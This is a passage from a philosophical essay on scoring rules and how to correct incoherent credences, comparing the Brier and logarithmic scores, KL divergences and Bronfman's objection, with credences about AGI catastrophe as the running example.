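Someone who treats the stated credences as data might prefer the reversed binary KL divergence. Suppose that 0.20 and 0.10 were frequencies, from 20 successes in 100 independent trials and 10 in another 100, and that both sets of trials had the same underlying chance of success, x. The probability of these results is proportional to x³⁰(1 − x)¹⁷⁰, which is highest at x = 0.15, the maximum-likelihood estimate. The logarithm of this probability is a constant minus 100 times the reversed divergence, so the same x minimizes the divergence.

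On this reading the weights are sample sizes. If the first number came from 400 trials and the second from 100, the estimate is 90 successes out of 500, or 0.18, which is what a weight of 0.8 on D gives. There are no such trials for whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2040, so the forecaster would have to decide how large a sample each of their opinions is worth, which may be harder than forming the opinions.

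### Absolute distance and betting losses

Under absolute distance (the city-block distance from earlier), every shared credence from 0.10 to 0.20 is equally near, because each additional hundredth of change adds the same amount to the distance. Under the Brier score, moving D another hundredth adds more the further D has already moved, so splitting the change between D and T gives a smaller total than moving D alone.

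Under absolute distance, even a slight difference in weight breaks the tie. The nearest correction is 0.20 for both D and T if D has more weight, and 0.10 for both if T does. Adding the credence of 0.80 in not-D has the same effect as giving D more weight, so it moves the correction to 0.20. The Brier correction is a weighted mean of the clashing credences, while the absolute-distance correction is a weighted median.

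Absolute distance is more closely connected to betting than to scoring. In de Finetti's betting test, the opponent who trades tickets on D and T with the forecaster is sure to make at least 0.10. Larger tickets would increase the forecaster's loss without making the forecaster more incoherent, so a betting measure of incoherence has to divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets.

Konek works through a version that divides the sure loss by the sum of the stakes. Joshua, with credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails, would sell both tickets for a total of 0.4 and then pay out 1 on whichever side came up. His sure loss is 0.6 on stakes of 2, a rate of 0.3. The AI forecaster's rate is 0.10 divided by 2, or 0.05. Another version divides by the largest single stake, which gives 0.6 for Joshua and 0.10 for the AI forecaster.

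Each of these rates is also a distance from coherence. The AI forecaster's 0.10 is the smallest sum of absolute changes that would make its credences coherent, and the 0.05 is the smallest possible value for the largest change to any one credence. The rates equal these distances for every finite list of propositions, because finding the opponent's best bets and finding the smallest change are two forms of the same optimization problem.

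Staffel objects to dividing by the sum of the stakes, because the result can then reflect only a person's worst contradiction. Suppose the AI forecaster also gives 0.20 to people landing on Mars by 2040 and 0.10 to a crewed spacecraft reaching Mars by then. The opponent can guarantee twice the profit, but this takes twice the total stakes, so the rate stays at 0.05. Dividing by the largest stake gives 0.20, double the earlier figure. Staffel therefore favours dividing by the largest stake, along with absolute distance, for judging how incoherent a person's credences are overall.

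That is a reasonable case for absolute distance as a measure of how much is wrong, but it gives little help in deciding what to change. Dividing by the sum of the stakes gives no more help. The corresponding distance gives a unique correction of 0.15 for D and T alone, but it counts only the largest change, so any other credence on the list could also move by up to 0.05 without increasing the distance. A forecaster who gave 0.30 to an unrelated proposition could move it to 0.26 or 0.34 and still have a "nearest" correction, as long as the result was coherent.

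The distance measure may also be unsuited to the scoring rule. De Bona and Staffel show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that valuing accuracy is compatible with valuing coherence for some pairs of measures, but not all. Absolute distance and the Brier score are a poor match for choosing a correction. Lowering D to 0.10 is one of the smallest changes in absolute distance that restores coherence, but it raises the Brier penalty by 0.17 if AGI causes a catastrophe.

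Pairing absolute distance with absolute error doesn't help. A rival forecast would need credences in D and T that add up to less than 0.30 to have a lower absolute error if AGI doesn't arrive, and to more than 0.30 to have a lower one if AGI causes a catastrophe. So no rival forecast dominates the stated credences, even though they are incoherent. De Bona and Staffel suggest using mismatches between measures as evidence against particular measures of inaccuracy or incoherence. A mismatch alone doesn't show which measure is at fault, but absolute error already has the defect of rewarding forecasters for misstating their credences.

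Konek objects to using betting losses as a measure of practical value. Suppose Joshua has to choose between an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and another that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the coin's actual chance of heads, the first is worth 3.8 on average and the second 4.6. If he relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he picks the second. Moving to 0.5 for both sides of the coin lowers his rate of guaranteed loss from 0.3 to zero, so bookmakers can no longer exploit him, but he now picks the first option, which is worth less on average.

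Konek still thinks betting is relevant, since a sure loss is a sign that something is wrong with a person's credences. Konek proposes measuring how well credences guide action across all the decisions a person might face, which strictly proper scores can do. Which of those scores is appropriate depends on which decisions the person expects to face.

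## Whether one correction is better under every scoring rule

The forecaster who gives D (catastrophe) 0.20 and T (AGI) 0.10 can guarantee a better Brier score by moving to some coherent forecasts, and a better logarithmic score by moving to others. A forecast that improves on the stated credences under one score can do worse than them under another. The logarithmic correction, 1/7 for both, has a Brier penalty of 1.469 if AGI causes a catastrophe, compared with 1.450 for the stated credences. If no single forecast beats the stated credences under every reasonable score, it is unclear what the forecaster loses by keeping them.

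### Bronfman's objection

Aaron Bronfman raised this problem for Joyce's 1998 argument in an unpublished paper. According to Joyce, Franz Huber and Alan Hájek came up with the same objection independently. It goes roughly like this:

1. The accuracy argument calls incoherent credences irrational because some other forecast is sure to be more accurate.
2. Many scores are reasonable measures of accuracy.
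3. Each of those scores has its own set of forecasts that dominate a given incoherent one, and no forecast may belong to all the sets.
4. When none does, any forecast the incoherent person moves to might turn out less accurate than the old one by some reasonable score.

So the person has no safe move, and the argument hasn't shown that staying put is a mistake.

Joyce illustrates the problem with two imaginary theories of human well-being. One ranks living in Sydney above living in Boston, and Boston above the Australian town of Coober Pedy. The other reverses the order. On both theories, a Bostonian would be better off somewhere in Australia, but no place in Australia is better than Boston on both.

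The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says it is plausible that a person in this position may keep their incoherent credences. It adds that a forecast that dominates under one score may risk a very high penalty under another. For example, the Brier correction for the forecaster discussed earlier, who gave 0.90 to AGI without a catastrophe, 0.50 to no AGI and 0.05 to a catastrophe, lowers the last credence to 0. This is sure to improve the Brier score, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite if the catastrophe happens.

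### Phil, and the same numbers in the AI example

Pettigrew (2018), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, gives the example of Phil, who has a credence of 0.9 in a proposition X and 0.2 in its negation. Some forecasts dominate Phil's credences under the logarithmic score and others dominate them under the spherical score, but no forecast, coherent or not, dominates them under both.

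Both scores treat a credence of 0.9 in X like a credence of 0.1 in not-X, so Phil has in effect given not-X both 0.2 and 0.1, the same numbers the AI forecaster gave to D and T. D and T are both false if AGI never arrives, which corresponds to X being true, and both true if AGI causes a catastrophe, which corresponds to X being false. The AI forecaster also faces a third case, harmless AGI, and an extra case can only make dominance harder. So no forecast dominates the AI forecaster's credences under both scores either.

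To see how close the two scores come to agreeing, consider forecasts that give D and T the same credence x. Under the logarithmic score, x does better than the stated credences if there is no AGI when (1 − x)² is greater than 0.80 × 0.90, and better if there is a catastrophe when x² is greater than 0.20 × 0.10. Harmless AGI adds no further limit, because D moves down towards 0 and T moves up towards 1. The same calculation for the other scores gives these ranges:

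| Score | Dominating credence in both D and T | Dominating credence in X for Phil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic | 0.141 to 0.151 | 0.849 to 0.859 |
| Brier | 0.149 to 0.158 | 0.842 to 0.851 |
| Spherical | 0.152 to 0.161 | 0.839 to 0.848 |

In the last column, Phil's credence in not-X is 1 minus the credence in X. The Brier range overlaps both of the others. The logarithmic and spherical ranges are only about 0.0006 apart, so the example may look like a numerical coincidence.

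Other pairs of scores conflict for every clash of this kind, so this conflict isn't an accident. The score behind generalized KL gives a penalty of x to a credence x in something false. If AGI doesn't arrive, the forecaster's total penalty is the sum of the two credences, so a better forecast must have a sum below 0.30. One of the strictly proper scores built with Joyce's recipe gives a penalty of 1 − x to a credence x in something true. If AGI causes a catastrophe, a better forecast by that score must have a sum above 0.30. No forecast can meet both conditions. The same argument applies whatever the two stated credences are. So if every additive strictly proper score is legitimate and a forecaster is more confident of D than of T, no other forecast is an improvement under all of them.

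Allowing non-additive scores as well makes it harder to find one correction that is better under every score, because it must be better under more scores. In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss regards additivity as mainly a simplifying assumption.

### Three readings of "legitimate measure"

Pettigrew asks what it could mean to say that the legitimate measures of inaccuracy are the additive, continuous, strictly proper ones. He considers three answers, named after positions in debates about vague words such as "bald", and argues that the case for coherence fails under each.

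According to epistemicism, one measure is correct, but nobody can know which. Phil is then uncertain about both whether X is true and which measure is correct. If the only candidates are the logarithmic and spherical scores, there are four possibilities. No alternative forecast is more accurate than Phil's in all four, so none dominates Phil's credences when the uncertainty about the measure is part of the decision.

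Supervaluationism holds that the idea of inaccuracy is too vague to determine a single numerical measure. One forecast is then definitely more accurate than another only if it is more accurate by every legitimate measure. For the AI forecaster, if AGI is harmless, 0.15 for both D and T is more accurate than the stated credences by all three scores in the table. If AGI causes a catastrophe, 0.15 is more accurate by the logarithmic and Brier scores but less accurate by the spherical score, so there is no fact about which forecast is more accurate. No forecast is definitely more accurate than the stated credences in every case, so again nothing dominates them.

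On the subjectivist reading, each person may choose any legitimate measure. Once someone with incoherent credences has chosen one, other forecasts dominate those credences by that measure, so the argument for coherence works. Pettigrew thinks this reading assumes too much, because if all these measures are permissible, it should also be permissible to care about accuracy without picking one. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents subjectivism as a reply to Bronfman, since subjectivism gives each person specific advice, but the entry raises much the same worry.

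The subjectivist reading seems fine for people whose forecasts are graded, because the forecasting platform has already chosen the scoring rule. The objection is stronger for someone who just wants accurate beliefs about AI, which is the kind of person Joyce's argument is meant for.

A person who can't choose a score might average the candidates. An average of strictly proper scores is itself strictly proper, so the dominance theorem applies to it. With equal parts of the logarithmic and spherical scores, the nearest correction for D and T is about 0.145 each, and it lowers the average of the two penalties however the facts turn out. But the spherical penalty alone still rises if there is a catastrophe. The result also depends on the units. Multiplying the spherical score by ten, which makes no difference to anyone who uses only that score, moves the correction to 0.150. Averaging therefore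 requires choosing relative weights for the scores, and it's hard to see how a person who couldn't choose a score would choose the weights.

Pettigrew's own remedy is to narrow the class of legitimate measures so that every incoherent forecast has an alternative that dominates it under all of them. He requires the divergence to be symmetric, which leaves only the Brier score.

Pettigrew's later work with Robbie Williams, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an explicit improvement on the account in his 2016 book, doesn't narrow the class in this way. When a person gives the same credence to every proposition on a list, the newer account requires a measure to count that credence as most accurate if it equals the share of the propositions that are true. Together with additivity and continuity, this requirement admits exactly the additive, continuous, strictly proper scores.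 No single change to Phil's credences is an improvement under all of these scores, so anyone who adopts the newer account needs another answer to Bronfman.

### Whether the argument has to say where to move

According to Pettigrew, Joyce thinks the objection is plausible only to someone who accepts a principle called Dominators. This principle says that a person whose credences are dominated is irrational and should move to a dominating forecast that is not itself dominated. Joyce rejects it because an argument can show that a set of credences is flawed without showing what should replace it, and because a person's evidence might count against every forecast that dominates their own.

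Joyce had already made a similar point in his 2009 paper. People with incoherent credences can work out, from the properties of reasonable scores alone, that some alternative is better than what they have, even if they can't tell which. People with coherent credences can't be in that position. Some score may rate an incoherent forecast as more accurate than theirs in some case, but they know that some coherent forecast is sure to beat the incoherent one by that same score.

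He also argued that the objection applies only if there is no fact about which measure is correct. If one ethical theory is true and every serious candidate requires helping people in need, then people ought to help them, even if nobody knows which theory is true. Similarly, if each context has one correct measure and incoherence is a defect under every candidate, then it is a defect even if nobody knows which measure is correct.

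Pettigrew agrees that Dominators is false, but says that his version of the objection relies instead on the three readings. On two of them, nothing dominates Phil's credences in the relevant sense, so there is no defect to diagnose. He then applies the objection to Joyce's preferred form of the argument, which replaces the rule about choosing between options with the principle that if one forecast dominates another, every consistent body of evidence supports the first better. If accuracy is indeterminate, no forecast definitely dominates Phil's, so the principle doesn't apply. If there is one true but unknown measure, Phil can know that some forecast has better support than his without knowing which one. Pettigrew suspects that this makes Phil irrational, so he concedes that Joyce's version probably withstands the objection on that reading.

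Ordinary contradictions give Joyce's reply some support, but only if there is one true measure of accuracy. A person who believes two incompatible claims is making a mistake, even if they know that one of the claims is false but not which to give up. In that case, though, one particular belief is false, whereas if accuracy is indeterminate, no particular forecast is the better one. Even if there is one true measure, Joyce's reply only defends the claim that the credences are faulty. A forecaster can't use it to decide what to say instead of 0.20 and 0.10.

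### When the plain average is enough

Restricting the class of scores less severely than Pettigrew does is enough to deal with D and T. Suppose the score is additive, gives the two credences equal weight, and is strictly convex in the credence, meaning that each penalty curve bends upward everywhere. The penalty at a halfway point is then lower than the average of the penalties at the two ends, which is a case of Jensen's inequality:

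s(i, 0.15) < ½ s(i, 0.20) + ½ s(i, 0.10),

where i is 1 if the propositions are true and 0 if they are false. Doubling both sides shows that 0.15 for both beats the stated credences when D and T are both true and when they are both false. If AGI is harmless, each credence moves towards the truth, so the penalty falls in that case too.

The plain average therefore dominates under every such score, including the Brier and logarithmic scores. A forecaster graded by both is sure to improve each score by moving to 0.15. Moving to the logarithmic correction of 1/7 does not guarantee this, because it does worse than the original credences under the Brier score if there is a catastrophe.

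Joyce's 1998 condition on halfway forecasts gives the same result. When D and T are both true or both false, (0.20, 0.10) and the swapped pair (0.10, 0.20) are equally inaccurate under an equally weighted score, so the condition makes the halfway forecast, (0.15, 0.15), more accurate than either. Maher's weaker condition isn't enough because it allows the generalized KL score, under which (0.15, 0.15) only ties with the stated credences if AGI doesn't arrive. The result can also fail when the weights are unequal. For example, with 90% of the weight on D, moving both credences to 0.15 raises the Brier penalty if there is a catastrophe.

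Besides the average, any pair that still adds up to 0.30 but lies closer together than 0.20 and 0.10 dominates under all these scores, such as 0.12 for D and 0.18 for T. So a correction that dominates under every strictly convex score could leave the forecaster's p(doom) anywhere from just above 10% to 15%.

Some strictly proper scores aren't convex. Joyce notes that the spherical penalty for a true proposition bends downward at credences below about 0.36. Both of the forecaster's credences are in that region, which is why 0.15 does slightly worse than the stated credences under the spherical score if there is a catastrophe. Joyce also lists a family of strictly proper "power scores" as being in common use. In one of them, the penalty for a credence of x is 3x⁴ if the proposition is false and 1 − 4x³ + 3x⁴ if it is true. Under this score, a shared credence in D and T dominates the stated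 credences only between about 0.164 and 0.171. That range is entirely above the Brier range, and no forecast of any kind dominates under both this score and the Brier score.

Whether Bronfman's objection affects D and T therefore depends on whether a reasonable score has to be convex. Joyce argues that it does. Suppose an urn holds nine white balls and one black one, and a person has a credence of 0.1 that a ball drawn at random will be black. The drawn ball is in fact black. The person could take a pill that is equally likely to raise or lower this credence by 0.01 and leaves the credence in white alone. Under the Brier score, the pill makes the person's credences less accurate on average. Under the spherical score, it makes them slightly more accurate on average, although its effect has no connection with the colour of the ball. People who think that beliefs should change only in response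 to evidence will find that objectionable.

Defenders of strict propriety can reply that the person wouldn't take the pill, because under any strictly proper score, including the spherical one, people expect to do worse by changing their credences. Only someone who knows that the ball is black would recommend the pill. Joyce answers that taking it would still be objectively better, but he ultimately treats convexity as optional. Treating it as optional seems right, since the example depends on judging a policy from the point of view of someone who knows the answer.

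### Three propositions instead of two

The averaging argument works because coherence requires the same credence in D and T. It extends to a claim and its negation if the score treats truth and falsehood alike, so Phil could move to credences of 0.85 and 0.15 and improve under both the Brier and logarithmic scores. With three propositions, whether one correction is better under every scoring rule depends on the particular credences.

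Sometimes the nearest correction is the same under different scores. When the AI forecaster also gave 0.20 to AGI without a catastrophe, it was the same for every additive strictly proper score that uses the same smooth curve for all three propositions. That correction therefore improves on the original credences under all of these scores, convex or not, so Bronfman's objection doesn't apply.

On a partition, even the Brier and logarithmic scores can disagree. A forecaster discussed earlier gave credences of 0.60 to AGI without a catastrophe, 0.38 to no AGI and 0.05 to a catastrophe, which sum to 1.03. The table gives the penalties for these credences and for each score's correction.

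| Score and credences | AGI, no catastrophe | No AGI | Catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier, stated | 0.3069 | 0.7469 | 1.4069 |
| Brier, Brier correction | 0.3066 | 0.7466 | 1.4066 |
| Brier, logarithmic correction | 0.3079 | 0.7470 | 1.3855 |
| Logarithmic, stated | 1.040 | 1.935 | 4.390 |
| Logarithmic, logarithmic correction | 1.039 | 1.934 | 4.389 |
| Logarithmic, Brier correction | 1.030 | 1.927 | 4.573 |

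Neither correction dominates under the other scoring rule. The Brier correction lowers p(doom) from 0.05 to 0.04, which worsens the logarithmic score if the catastrophe happens. The logarithmic correction does slightly worse under the Brier score in the other two cases.

No compromise between them works either. Let u, v and z be the amounts by which some rival forecast lowers the three credences, in the order of the table, and let

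k = 0.60u + 0.38v + 0.05z.

Expanding the squares shows that the Brier penalty can fall in all three cases only if u, v and z are each less than k. This forces k to be positive, because the stated credences add up to more than 1. Since u and v are less than k, k must be less than 0.98k + 0.05z, and so z must be greater than 0.4k. Lowering the Brier penalty in all three cases therefore requires a fairly large cut in p(doom).

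The logarithmic score allows only a small one. If the catastrophe happens, lowering p(doom) raises the penalty and lowering the other two credences reduces it. Because the logarithmic penalty is convex, its total change is at least

z/0.05 − u/0.40 − v/0.62.

The penalty falls only if this is negative. Since u and v are less than k, that requires z to be less than about 0.21k. No cut can be both greater than 0.4k and less than 0.21k, so no forecast dominates under both scores. The same can happen when the credences add up to less than 1, as with 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05.

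The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper and strictly convex, and here they weight the propositions equally. Requiring convexity therefore doesn't answer Bronfman's objection in general. Guaranteeing every incoherent forecaster a correction that is better under every legitimate score would require ruling out at least one of these two scores, which are the ones forecasters use most.

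## Arguments for preferring one scoring rule

If either the Brier score or the logarithmic score were the only legitimate measure of accuracy, Bronfman's objection would no longer apply. The forecaster who gives 0.20 to D (catastrophe) and 0.10 to T (AGI) would have a single nearest correction, once the weights and the list of propositions were fixed. Philosophers and statisticians have argued for each score, often by proving that only that score has some attractive property. The dispute is mostly about why a measure of accuracy should have that property.

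### Scoring a distribution or scoring each proposition

Much of the case for the logarithmic score concerns the version that depends only on the credence in the outcome that occurred, not the version applied to D and T so far. In *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, Dunn (2018) calls a score partition-based if it applies to a whole distribution over a partition, and proposition-based if it applies to each credence separately.

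Suppose someone assigns credence 0.5 to no AGI, 0.3 to harmless AGI and 0.2 to catastrophe, and AGI turns out to be harmless. The partition-based logarithmic penalty is −ln 0.3, or 1.204. The proposition-based penalty also includes terms for the credences in the two false outcomes, which bring it to 2.120. For the Brier score, the two methods give the same sum on a partition.

The partition-based logarithmic score can't score the original forecast, because credences of 0.20 in D and 0.10 in T imply a credence of −0.10 in harmless AGI, and a negative number has no real logarithm. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, defends the rule for coherent forecasts and would leave the inaccuracy of incoherent ones undefined. Anyone who wants to use the rule to correct an incoherent forecast must therefore extend it, and the two KL divergences come from different extensions.

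### Distance arguments for the Brier score

Pettigrew argues for squared distance from two premises. The distance between forecasts should be an additive Bregman divergence, because only these combine two competing ideas of accuracy, closeness to the truth and calibration (the match between credences and frequencies). The distance should also be symmetric. If we set the divergence of p from c equal to that of c from p and rearrange, we get

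(φ(p) − φ(c)) / (p − c) = (φ′(p) + φ′(c)) / 2.

The left side is the average slope of φ between c and p, and the right side is the mean of its slopes at c and p. The two sides are equal for every pair of credences only if the slope changes at a constant rate, which makes φ quadratic and the score a multiple of the Brier score.

Pettigrew argues that the distance should be symmetric because we have a strong intuition that inaccuracy is a distance between a person's credences and the ideal ones, but no intuition about the direction in which to measure it. If direction mattered, he says, we would expect to have such an intuition. Dunn replies that lacking an intuition is no evidence of symmetry. He adds that credences and truth values are different kinds of thing. Asking how far a credence of 0.7 is from a proposition that is fully true seems different from asking how far certainty is from a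 proposition that is only 0.7 true, and the two distances need not be equal.

Selten's *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998) derives the Brier score from four axioms. The logarithmic score satisfies all of them except neutrality, so the argument for preferring the Brier score to it depends on that axiom. Neutrality requires that, when one of two theories is right, the wrong theory's expected extra penalty is the same whichever one is right.

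Suppose one theory puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. Under the Brier score, the expected extra penalty for stating the wrong theory's number is 0.0098, whichever theory is wrong. Under the logarithmic score, it is 0.367 for stating 0.1% when 10% is right, but only 0.100 for stating 10% when 0.1% is right. People worried about catastrophe may like this asymmetry because it penalizes understating the risk more than overstating it. But the logarithmic score does not treat catastrophe differently from other outcomes, and stating 99.9% when 90% is right also carries an expected extra penalty of 0.367.

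McCutcheon rejects neutrality by comparing two mirror-image mistakes. One person gives 1/2 to an event whose true probability is 1/4, and another gives 1/4 to an independent event whose true probability is 1/2. Under neutrality, these mistakes are equally bad. But if each person also has the correct credence in the other's event, and we grade them on the four combinations of the two events, their expected Brier penalties are 0.750 and 0.766, so the second person now looks worse. Under the logarithmic score, adding the correct credences leaves each person's expected extra penalty unchanged. This is a good objection to grading combinations with the Brier score, but it doesn't apply if we grade the two events separately, because the mistakes then stay equal.

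D'Agostino and Sinigaglia's axioms also single out the Brier score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their first condition says that a forecast's penalty is a sum of terms, each depending only on the difference between a credence and the truth. Their second applies the same formula to the differences between two people's credences. Suppose both people rank two propositions the same way, and then one person swaps the credences he or she gives them. Very roughly, the resulting distance should depend on the gaps between the credences, not on how high they are. Squared distance behaves this way because, if one person gives x and y and the other gives a and b, the swap adds 2(x − y)(a − b) to the distance.

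The encyclopedia objects that the axioms could as easily use ratios as differences. Using ratios permits a score that counts only the logarithms of the credences in true propositions, and that score doesn't support the dominance argument. The logarithmic score for D and T meets the first condition, since an error of size d receives a penalty of −ln(1 − d). It fails the second, but its defenders measure the distance between two people's credences by KL divergence and have little reason to accept a condition about differences.

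Leitgeb and Pettigrew give a more direct, geometric argument. They require inaccuracy to increase with the straight-line distance between the credences and the truth, and together with their other conditions this leaves only the Brier score. However, they give no reason for choosing straight-line distance, and the argument excludes absolute error only because of that choice. With city-block distance instead, the same conditions lead to absolute error, which can rank incoherent credences above coherent ones in every case.

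Axioms can support either squared distance or generalized KL divergence. Imre Csiszár characterized both axiomatically, and Pettigrew suggests choosing between them by their formal features. Adding the same amount to both forecasts leaves their squared distance unchanged, while multiplying both by the same factor multiplies their generalized KL divergence by that factor. The choice then depends on whether 0.01 and 0.02 are as close as 0.50 and 0.51, or as far apart, relative to their size, as 0.40 and 0.80.

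### Counting only the credence in what happened

McCutcheon's argument for the logarithmic score starts from information. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a number from 1 to 1,024, because each answer halves the possibilities and so supplies one bit of information. A weather forecaster who gives rain a credence of 1/4 learns two bits if it rains, because their credence quadruples to 1. If it stays dry, they learn about 0.415 bits. The logarithmic penalty (with logarithms to base 2) is the number of bits a person still had to learn.

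A theorem of Shuford, Albert and Massengill from 1966 makes the case more formal. Suppose the penalty is f(x), where x is the credence in the outcome that occurs, and there are at least three possible outcomes. A person with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ considers shifting a little credence from the third outcome to the first. If honesty is the best policy, the expected penalty can't change at first order, so

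p₁f′(p₁) = p₃f′(p₃).

This has to hold for every such pair, so x times f′(x) is constant, which gives f(x) = −k ln x. The original theorem assumed that f was smooth, and McCutcheon proves that this assumption is unnecessary.

McCutcheon's example of a coin toss, followed by a die roll if the coin lands tails, supports counting only the credence in the outcome that occurs. Amy gives 0.70 to heads, 0.10 to tails and then a six, and 0.20 to tails and then another number. Beatrice gives 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, so they agree about the coin but disagree about the die. If the coin lands heads, the Brier penalty is 0.140 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice. Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that was not rolled. The partition-based logarithmic penalty is 0.357 for both.

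The example fits AI forecasts well. Let heads stand for no AGI and a six for a catastrophe. Amy and Beatrice then both give AGI a probability of 0.30 but disagree about how dangerous it would be. If AGI never arrives, their disagreement remains untested, but the proposition-based logarithmic penalty on D and T is still 0.462 for Amy and 0.519 for Beatrice. McCutcheon's complaint therefore also applies to the logarithmic score used to correct D and T.

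The theorem also doesn't apply to single propositions, which have only two outcomes. The Brier penalty for one proposition is (1 − c)², where c is the credence in the outcome that occurred, so it depends only on c.

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis make a related argument against the Brier score, and Dunn answers it. A person gives credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to three hypotheses, the first of which is true. An experiment rules out the third, so the person updates to 1/3, 2/3 and 0. The Brier penalty rises from 0.875 to 0.889, while the partition-based logarithmic penalty falls from 1.386 to 1.099. Fallis and Lewis ask what could be bad about eliminating a false hypothesis.

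Dunn replies that true evidence can mislead. In his example, A, B and C are all true, and a person gives them credences of 0.2, 0.806 and 0.806. Learning that A is true raises the credence in A to 1 but lowers the credences in B and C to 0.03 each. The partition-based logarithmic score improves, because the credence that all three are true rises from 0.003 to 0.016. Dunn thinks the person has become less accurate, and that seems right if B and C matter in themselves. He recommends scoring each proposition separately, with more weight on those of interest, and doesn't choose between the Brier and logarithmic scores. In *Scoring in Context*, Douven likewise argues that some false hypotheses are nearer the truth than others, and that the right way to score depends heavily on context.

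### Splitting a question into stages

Some forecasts can be made in stages, such as whether AGI will arrive and, if so, whether it will cause a catastrophe. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) requires a score to give the same total whether a person forecasts in stages or all at once. If the score must also be strictly proper and depend only on the credence in what happened, it must be the logarithmic score.

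Their example has three outcomes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These match the probabilities of no AGI, harmless AGI and catastrophe for the earlier forecaster, who gave AGI 0.5 and catastrophe given AGI 0.4. If AGI arrives and is harmless, the logarithmic penalty is −ln 0.3 whether the three outcomes are scored together or in two stages, first AGI and then catastrophe given AGI, because logarithms turn products into sums. The Brier penalty is 0.78 when the outcomes are scored together, but 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82 when they are scored in stages.

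Under squared error, which of two people scores better can depend on whether their credences are graded separately or in combination. In McCutcheon's example, one person gives rain a credence of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo, and another gives 1/3 and 4/5. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. Adding the squared errors for the two cities gives penalties of 0.500 and 0.484, so the second person does better. Grading the four combinations of rain and no rain gives 0.750 and 0.844, so the first person does better. The logarithmic penalties are 1.386 and 1.322 with either method, so the second person does better both times.

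This matters in practice for large forecasts. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors has 2⁶³ possible sets of results. A forecaster graded by the logarithmic score can forecast one match at a time, conditional on the results so far, whereas one graded by the direct Brier score must give a credence for every possible set.

A defender of the Brier score can fix the questions in advance and accept that the choice of questions affects the ranking, though this is awkward when different surveys divide the same future into different questions. But stage-by-stage consistency requires the later credences to be conditional. Scoring unconditional credences in T and D separately isn't consistent in this way, even with the logarithmic score. For the same forecaster, it gives −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or 0.916, if AGI is harmless, rather than 1.204.

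### Updating on new evidence

According to Pettigrew, the main argument against squared distance is that it leads to a poor rule for updating credences. Evidence sometimes changes the probability of a proposition without making it certain. Richard Jeffrey's rule for such cases, Jeffrey conditionalization, holds fixed the probabilities conditional on that proposition and on its negation. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew found that minimizing expected Brier inaccuracy leads to a different rule, and they seemed readier to give up Jeffrey's rule than the Brier score. Ben Levinstein replied in 2012 that the logarithmic score leads to Jeffrey's rule, although he did not endorse the score.

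A hypothetical forecaster assigns probability 0.50 to no AGI, 0.45 to harmless AGI and 0.05 to catastrophe, which makes catastrophe 10% likely given AGI. News about computer chips then raises the probability of AGI to 0.90 but has no bearing on how dangerous AGI would be. Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probabilities of both AGI outcomes by 1.8, giving 0.81 and 0.09, which keeps the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 10%. Moving to the nearest distribution by squared distance instead adds 0.20 to each, giving 0.65 and 0.25, which raises that chance to 28%. If the news had lowered the probability of AGI to 0.30, the squared-distance method would have cut the probability of catastrophe to zero.

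Generalized KL agrees with Jeffrey's rule here. Binary KL divergence, which corresponds to the logarithmic score for separate propositions, disagrees with it. Binary KL gives 0.743 for AGI without catastrophe and 0.157 for AGI with catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe given AGI rises to 17%. The updating argument therefore favours the partition-based logarithmic score and generalized KL.

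Defenders of the Brier score can question whether updates should be chosen by nearness. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that, when a person expects to learn for certain which of several propositions is true, a plan to conditionalize has the lowest expected penalty under any strictly proper score. The Brier score is strictly proper, so it is compatible with ordinary conditionalization. But their result doesn't cover Jeffrey's uncertain evidence, and someone who corrects incoherence by moving the smallest squared distance must explain why they don't update in the same way.

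### Credences near zero

Joyce considers it an advantage that the Brier score penalizes extreme errors less severely than the logarithmic score. If D happens, the Brier penalty is 0.980 for a credence of 0.01 and only 0.999998 for a credence of one in a million. The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 13.8, and the penalty for a credence of zero is infinite. Selten objected that this infinite penalty makes it unforgivable to call an extremely improbable event impossible. He also thought the logarithmic score was too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, since people seldom have good reason to say 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰.

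McCutcheon thinks the infinite penalty is fair. Someone with a credence of zero in an event that keeps happening would lose bets against it forever, while someone who leaves even a one-in-a-trillion chance gets a penalty of only about 40 bits. He also points out that small probabilities rarely matter much on average. If the true chance that a coin lands neither heads nor tails is 10⁻⁵, stating 10⁻¹⁰ adds very little to the expected penalty, because the large penalty rarely applies.

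A heavy penalty for dismissing a risk seems useful in catastrophe forecasts. It discourages people from rounding the probability of an unlikely disaster down to zero, and it keeps the logarithmic correction from erasing small risks. But it is a weak incentive when the disaster is human extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the penalty.

Selten's worry about tiny probabilities has more force when the task is to correct an incoherent forecast. For the forecaster who gave D 0.10 and T 0.001, the logarithmic correction was 0.0104 for both. If they had given T 0.00001 instead, it would have been 0.00105. Few people could defend choosing 0.001 over 0.00001 for AGI, or the reverse, yet the choice changes the corrected p(doom) tenfold. The Brier correction changes only from 0.0505 to 0.0500. A score that is sensitive to small probabilities pulls the correction toward a small credence,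 whether the forecaster meant it seriously or chose it carelessly.

### Combining opinions

Pettigrew also asks whether it matters if we correct each person's credences before combining them or combine them first and correct the result. Linear pooling takes the arithmetic average of people's credences in each proposition. Geometric pooling takes the geometric average for each proposition and then divides each result by their total. The table gives the final credence in a 2019 flu pandemic when Amira has credence 0.5 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation, Benito has 0.2 and 0.6, and their weights are 0.4 and 0.6 respectively.

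| Pooling | Correction | Correct, then pool | Pool, then correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
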